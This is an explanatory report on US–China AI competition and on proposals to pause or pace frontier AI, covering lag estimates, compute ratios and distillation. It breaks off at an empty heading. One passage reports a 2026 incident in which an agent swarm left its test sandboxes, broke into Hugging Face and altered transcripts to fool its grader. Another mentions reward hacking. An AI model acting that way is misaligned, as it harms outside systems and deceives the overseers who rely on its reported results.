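# Slowing frontier AI while the United States and China compete

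## The two AI industries and what slowing down means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, and in 2026 they have released stronger ones every few weeks. Some of those companies' leaders and more than a thousand of their employees now say that the world may need to slow this down so that safety work can keep up. The standard objection is that neither country can risk slowing down while the other continues. The strength of this objection depends on what "slowing down" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

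### Who builds the models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, lead the American industry. Google (through its Google DeepMind laboratory, with its Gemini models), Facebook's owner Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, judged in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that the others would find it hard to catch up. The technology columnist Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that Google had fallen behind again after a period near the front.

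80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, divides China's AI developers into large technology companies and a handful of start-ups. The large companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, which is behind TikTok, and Xiaomi, better known for its phones. All three have many other businesses. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are start-ups. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said that training it had cost about $6 million. Nvidia, the American chip designer, then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

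The American AI industry is much larger than the Chinese one. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The United States also has roughly 16 times as much compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, though Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage. Either ratio makes it surprising that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months.

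The two industries also differ in how they release their models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run it. Most Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of their best models, while the American leaders mostly keep theirs and sell access. Giving the weights away has made Chinese models popular, including in the United States, but it makes earning money harder. It also makes slowing down harder, because a company that sells access can withdraw a model, but no one can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already copied. Fortune (2026) reported that customers lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026.

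### How a frontier model is made

The work falls roughly into four stages, and a company or a government could apply the brake at any of them.

Pretraining comes first and was long the most expensive stage. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and other data, and the model predicts each next fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This takes many chips running for a long time, so proposals to limit AI often start from compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A data centre is easy to find, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that one training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering recipe questions.

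Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The developer gives the model tasks, such as a mathematics problem or software to repair, and a scoring program (the "grader") rewards the attempts that succeed. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that scored well more likely. This stage does much to turn a predictor of text into an agent, a system that carries out a long series of actions towards a goal. It can also teach a model to score well without doing the task. A company can stop this stage while pretraining continues, or exclude certain kinds of task from it.

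After training a model, the company's staff test it, write code with it and use it for research, including research on the next model. Recursive self-improvement begins at this stage, as AI systems help to build stronger ones, which then help to build the next. A rule on internal use might bar a developer from using a new model to build its successor for a fixed time after training.

Release is the last stage and the only one that most people see. A company can open a model to everyone at once, give customers access in tiers, or publish the weights. Release is also the easiest stage for governments to regulate, and the White House plan that Siegler described in August 2026 applies to it. Officials would vet frontier models before wide release, but that alone would not restrict the other three stages.

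### Four things that "slowing down" can mean

A pause is a stop to some or all frontier training or release. Its advocates disagree about what should trigger it. A general moratorium starts on a set date, regardless of what anyone has found in the models. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead proposes that developers stop when an evaluation finds a sufficiently dangerous ability. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause in that case. Astral Codex Ten notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and that even Pause AI, the most extreme group it considers, asks mainly for an international treaty that includes China. The objection that China would carry on regardless does not apply to that proposal, though doubts about whether China would sign or comply do.

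Pacing means developing AI more slowly than possible, without stopping, so that safety work keeps up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Others use the term more loosely. Siegler observed that OpenAI used the word "pacing" when it suspended development of some of its models in August 2026.

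A delayed release means the public has to wait for a model that already exists. According to Fortune, officials found that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those behind the earlier restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI then had to postpone the model's general release and limit access by tier. Such a delay can keep a dangerous tool from criminals for a while, but it may not slow frontier development at all if the company keeps using the model to build the next one.

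Last, regulation can slow development as a side effect. A law that requires safety tests or incident reports takes up staff time and some compute, even if lawmakers don't intend to change the pace. Astral Codex Ten put the combined effect of concrete safety demands on the race with China at perhaps 1–2%. That is one writer's rough estimate, but even if it is several times too low, such rules would cause much less delay than a six-month stop. Lawmakers can also slow development on purpose. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Anyone who argues that America would "lose to China" therefore needs to specify which of these measures they object to, since the delays range from almost nothing to months or years.

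### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The idea first reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause.

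Three years later, supporters of the argument had an incident to cite. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The model ran as a swarm of agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate a program from the outside world. According to The American Conservative, the sandboxes shared a software repository, and the agents began to communicate through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, though nobody had asked them to. Afterward they altered the transcripts of their activity to fool the automated grader.

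Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. But the episode happened during internal testing, so a rule that governed only releases would not have prevented it. Amodei also reports similar though less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. Alberto leaves open whether the hacks of 2026 came from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, and thinks the answer makes no difference. It does matter somewhat, because if negligence was the main cause, better sandboxes might do more good per month of delay than slower research would, although companies in a hurry are also likely to build bad sandboxes.

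On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 names, and the programmer and blogger Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms before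 the government got involved.

The companies welcomed the statement but promised little. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" frontier models might develop so quickly that the world would need to pace their development, as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported. Anthropic, which had already urged the major laboratories in June to consider a coordinated pause, pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. The day after the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the prevailing view among AI's builders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

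### Amodei's essay of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. In 2023, a pause made little sense to him because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to study the risks of powerful AI on them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Present models do show the faults that safety researchers want to study, so a month of delay now allows research that was not possible then. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

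Two developments changed his mind. The first is that AI, he says, has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation to support this timeline.

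His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's, a permanent place inside it. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and look at the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Altman followed.
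2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law stands in the way of some such agreements, so the companies would need an antitrust waiver from the government.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels of agreement, which run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

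The first step is meant to make a later promise to slow down believable. Frontier AI development would slow only with the second and third steps.

China sets the limit on the second step. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) summarizes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead; beyond that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Amodei fears this because those projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they came through unharmed, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

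Suppose that American developers reach each level of capability *L* months before Chinese developers, and then delay their own work by a total of *d* months. If the Chinese pace stays the same, the lead shrinks to *L* − *d* months, so a delay of about six months would eliminate a lead of about six months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. On his own premises, slowing down only within the democracies cannot provide that much time unless the lead grows or China agrees to slow down as well.

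He pursues both. He wants tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he writes that such measures could significantly widen the American lead "over the next 3-5 years". The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible, since the lead can also grow because China slows. The political difficulty is that restrictions that gain time for the second step antagonise the government whose cooperation the third step requires, as Beijing's first response showed. A foreign ministry spokesman spoke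 of "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The premises are also open to question. The calculation above assumes that China's pace is fixed, but Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models. To the extent that they do, slowing American development would slow theirs too, which would give the United States more room to slow down. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, questions what the lead refers to. One country might have the better model while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles, in which case no single number of months would show how far the leader could slow down. He also thinks the claim that a Chinese lead would result in Chinese military domination has been asserted more than shown.

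The essay divided industry from government in the United States. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it within days. President Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The American Conservative raised the suspicion that heavy rules would crush new competitors and leave Anthropic and a few others with a cartel. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed the plan with proposed principles for legislation.

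## How fast the frontier moves and how far behind China is

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If he is right, the size of the United States' lead over China limits how much it could slow down alone. Estimates of that lead made in 2026 range from zero to a year. Those based on independent tests mostly fall between four and eight months, and much of the spread comes from which tests people used and which dates they compared.

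### Two measures of the pace

No single test can track AI progress for long, because the best models soon score close to 100% and the test no longer shows which is better. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have taken every test, so Epoch uses all the results to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models jointly. The unit is arbitrary, but scores can be compared across years. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026.

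Epoch estimates that the top score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. It rose about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a rate of 13 points a year, which is close to that trend.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 uses a slower doubling time of about four months.

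In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are long enough. The doubling time is therefore better evidence about the period up to early 2026 than about the months since, which changed Amodei's mind.

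### How often the lead changes hands

American companies release new models so often that one rarely holds first place for long. By scaling01's count, three came out in the seven weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a week before Kimi K3. In Epoch AI's scores, the top position passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. On February 5, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model, and the two scored 0.6 points apart.

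Margins that small are well within measurement error, so some of these changes may not be real. Still, the changes show how briefly a company leads its American rivals.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models can still rank high for a few weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and ninth by mid-September. Newer American models had overtaken it. A model's rank depends on how many companies have released models recently, so it is a poor guide to how far behind a country is.

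### Computing a lag

China's lag is the number of months between the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach a given level of capability. GPT-5 reached 150 points in Epoch AI's scores on August 7, 2025. The first Chinese model to come within half a point of that was Zhipu's GLM-5.1, with 149.9 on April 7, 2026, eight months later.

Epoch AI calculates the gap slightly differently. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and measures the time since the leading American model was last no better, counting scores within one point as equal. By this measure, GLM-5.1 was only about four and a half months behind when it came out. The best American score had hardly moved after GPT-5, and no American model was more than a point better than GLM-5.1 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. The same scores therefore give a gap of eight months when counted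 from the date American models reached GLM-5.1's level, or four and a half months when counted from the date they surpassed it by more than a point.

Epoch repeats the calculation for every day since 2023. The average lag is seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Because the calculation is daily, it includes the time between Chinese releases, when the lag grows by a day each day. The average includes the long early gaps and no data from 2026, so it describes the past three years better than the present.

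The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, which is about eight months of progress at 14 or 15 points a year. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a claim that the lag has changed by a month between releases still deserves little trust.

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models from any country trail closed ones. Its May figures put the best open-weight models an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed models since January 2026. An earlier edition put the gap at three months and about 7 points. This gap is closely related to the one between the countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But the four-month average covers a few months of 2026, while the seven-month average for Chinese models covers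 2023 to 2025, so the two don't show that open-weight developers are three months ahead of Chinese ones. The four-month and 8-point figures also don't match the usual pace of progress, at which 8 points would take more than six months.

### What the government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations, where a marker has to judge the pupils and the questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

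*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

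Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a newer Chinese model from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, with earlier American models. GLM-5.2, released on June 16, matched GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and Opus 4.6 of February 2026 on cyber tasks. The release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and a little over four months on cyber tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills and reached a similar result. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, as it had in the American tests. The gap was somewhat larger in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start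 to finish. This larger gap matters for the argument about slowing down because the swarm that broke into Hugging Face was dangerous for its ability to keep a long operation going.

Kimi K3 was the strongest challenge to the view that the American lead was stable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks on them. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

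The institutes also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. China has reached this level if a single success is enough, and it may well be enough to threaten a small, badly protected network. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there is weaker evidence about well-guarded targets.

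The assessment doesn't give the lag in months, but Chris McGuire, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), read it as putting Kimi K3 closer to six months behind on cyber.

The newest figures are from late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models, but this projection depends on both restrictions holding.

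### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests can matter more than anything else when measuring the gap. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Both sets of results can be accurate. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%, which alone would suggest that China had caught up. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, which DeepSeek had no obligation to do. But outsiders can't repeat the private tests, and CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors. The British results are therefore a useful check, though they cover only cyber skills.

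A percentage gap on one benchmark doesn't show how many months China is behind. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. The American model may also have little room left to improve on LiveBench, in which case the gap would shrink however fast the frontier moved.

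Training aimed at benchmarks makes public tests even less reliable. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and treats this as standard industry practice. It adds that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because they directly affect its share price. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, the researcher gleech suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to tasks they haven't seen. If so, public tests overstate their ability and understate China's lag. CAISI's results are consistent with this, but a few private tests are weak evidence about a whole country's models.

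SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that companies' own scores run about 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. This need not contradict gleech, because SPAR compared two measurements of the same model on the same benchmark. That comparison can reveal an inflated score, but not whether a model had trained on similar questions. The same analysis found that the measured gap between the countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

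Epoch dates a model by its public release. But an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The American lead is then longer than the gap between public releases. The article adds two months for this, which would raise the estimated lead from seven months to nine. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, without a published calculation, and the right number must vary from model to model.

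The distinction between the two dates also matters for policy. If the government made American companies hold finished models back for longer, the lag Epoch measures would shrink because American release dates would move later, even if the companies' research did not slow.

### A six-week delay and a one-year slowdown

These examples assume that China is seven months behind and that its pace stays the same. A six-week delay in American development shortens the American lead by about 1.4 months, to 5.6. A slowdown that makes every American model a year late puts China five months ahead. "A one-year slowdown" can also mean a year of work at half speed, which delays American models by only six months and leaves the United States one month ahead. The table repeats these calculations for a lag of four months, the low end of the estimates, and for nine, which is Epoch's average plus ChinaTalk's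 two months. It converts months to index points at 14.5 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. A minus sign means China leads.

| American slowdown | Months lost | Index points lost | Lead left from 4 months | Lead left from 7 months | Lead left from 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| One year at half speed | 6 | 7.3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Every model one year late | 12 | 14.5 | −8 | −5 | −3 |

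The six-week delay leaves the United States ahead on every estimate in the table. It sets the United States back 1.7 points on Epoch's index, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the change might not be visible in the index. The full-year delay loses the lead on every estimate. The outcome depends on the lag estimate only for the year at half speed, where the United States stays ahead if China is seven months behind but loses the lead if China is four months behind.

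The subtraction is a simplification because it assumes that China's pace stays fixed and that every month brings the same amount of progress. If AI systems speed up AI research, a month's delay next year will lose more points than a month's delay did last year, and a seven-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability. If time horizons double every four months, a model seven months behind can manage tasks about 30% as long as the leader's. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, that falls to about 19%.

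The subtraction also cannot show how large a lead the United States needs. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the country was "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counted. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, heard several people in Washington say they would be more comfortable with pacing if the lead were larger. When she asked them how far ahead would be far enough, none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

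## How Chinese developers keep up, and what chip controls do

American AI companies have many times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet their best models are only months ahead. This is partly because even a large multiple of compute produces a fairly short lead. Chinese developers also learn from American models, use American chips and do good engineering. People disagree about how much each of these factors contributes, and the answer affects which American policies would lengthen the lead.

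### Sixteen to one or nine to one

The higher of the two ratios in common use, about 16 to 1, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk describes the estimate as comparing the top American laboratories with the Chinese ones, including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same number for the two countries as a whole, which looks like a looser reading of the same estimate.

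The lower ratio, about 9 to 1, comes from Forethought, a research organisation. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) applies it to all the AI compute in each country, including chips that serve customers. Both ratios could be right if the leading American laboratories hold a larger share of their country's chips than the Chinese laboratories do of China's. Parrack also puts one leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. That is hard to reconcile with 16 to 1 unless the counterpart has much more compute than most Chinese laboratories. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a national ratio of 5 to 1.

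According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China's share of the chips in use is much larger than its share of production, mainly because many of the chips it uses are American.

### From compute to months

IFP concluded from past increases in AI capabilities with compute that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation lets China recover about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months match the lag that 80,000 Hours reports from dozens of tests.

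A simple rule reproduces these figures. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio *R*:

lead = *c* × log₂ *R*.

A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months makes *c* 3.25 months per doubling. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times as many chips would cut the ratio to 4, or two doublings, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months.

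The same rule shows how much the implied lead depends on the ratio. The last column of the table is the lead implied by compute alone minus the 6.5-month lead measured in tests.

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone | Left for distillation and everything else to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Top laboratories | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 | The two countries, higher estimate | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
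| 5 to 1 | The two countries, lower estimate | 7.5 months | 1 month |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory on each side | 5.9 months | Nothing |

If the right comparison is between single laboratories, the difference in compute explains China's whole lag, and China gains nothing measurable from copying. One company trains each model, which supports that comparison. But ideas spread quickly among American companies, so each also benefits from the others' experiments.

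IFP's estimate also assumes that the historical relation between compute and capability still holds and that a given amount of compute is equally productive in both countries. Evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk says that IFP calibrated its figure against data such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

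That is a large gain, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning, into a much smaller one. A company that wants to build a frontier model from Claude's answers has less access to the original model's reasoning and needs to produce a much more capable model. Hindustan Times also quotes Saif Khan, who estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. His estimate is close to IFP's but hardly independent of it, because he co-wrote IFP's report on automated AI research, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it.

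### Distillation on an industrial scale

To distil a model, a developer asks it a great many questions, records the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same text. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the American companies' industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation without the original developer's permission.

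Distillation is attractive because it lets a follower skip much of the search that the leaders now do in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a hard problem many times, and most of the compute goes to attempts that fail. Hindustan Times reports that American companies use more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on just the successful attempts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026). It also found that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

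Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them in three months, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks.

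The September total is about eleven times the February one, but the two reports cover different periods and companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detection. Anthropic also produced the counts itself and has a commercial interest in the subject. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a February memo to Congress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

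The number of messages is a poor measure of how much a model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed Anthropic's account of the three companies' February campaigns and judged the likely effect very mixed. Much distillation uses another model to clean up and refine data that a company already has, and several models could do that. But a small amount of good data in an area where a model is weak can improve it greatly.

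In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. Khaleej Times reports that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. They have a point that the practice is common. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

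The American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, check reasoning that customers send back to them, and use programs called classifiers to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

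These are the companies' own measurements of how much data gets out, and nobody has yet shown how that data affects Chinese models. Anthropic does not expect the defences to work permanently. They may also cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times, so it has a financial reason to relax them if the threat seems to ease.

The Chinese company ByteDance has stopped distilling other companies' models, at least officially. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from doing so. The reported reasons were fear of the White House and a belief that copying Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let it pull ahead.

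### What else a follower can buy, read or steal

Training data gets cheaper with age. Developers buy specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. The frontier companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and ChinaTalk says suppliers often sell them more widely some months later, at a far lower price. A laboratory that waits could therefore get the same training result as an equally good one that didn't, for much less money. Qian confirms that Chinese laboratories buy such material and says China's own industry for it is at a very early stage.

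Methods also spread without theft. Researchers publish, talk and change jobs, and once others learn that something works, they know where to put their effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Seven months is about the length of China's average lag, but a single academic project is little evidence to generalise from.

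Theft could matter more than all of this. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the finished model at once, though they would still need chips to run it. Parrack, citing work by the research organisation RAND, writes that the frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a determined state. He calls a lead "functionally illusory" if a rival could take it overnight. IFP leaves theft out of its calculation because there is no public estimate of how much it has already contributed to Chinese progress.

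### Chinese efficiency

Chinese developers have made real technical advances, mostly in getting more from fewer chips. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined DeepSeek's methods in early 2025 and concluded that American companies had independently found some of them but that others were "genuinely new" (Fortune, 2025).

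The famous training cost of about $6 million exaggerates this efficiency. The Straits Times reports that the full training of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. That is roughly $2 per chip-hour, which leaves little or nothing for salaries, failed experiments or earlier research.

Chinese efficiency gains shorten the American lead only while American companies lack the same methods. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek*, distinguish two effects of a more efficient method. It lets a company with few chips reach an existing level of ability, and it lets a company with many chips reach a higher one. In the formula above, a method that doubles the value of everyone's compute doesn't change *R*, so it doesn't change the lead. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, which helps American companies adopt its methods.

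Chinese developers could still keep an advantage if they found such methods faster than anyone else. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI's Anson Ho, doubts they would, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. This seems right in general. But a shortage of chips also gives engineers a strong reason to look for savings that a richer company might not bother with, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

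### American chips in Chinese hands

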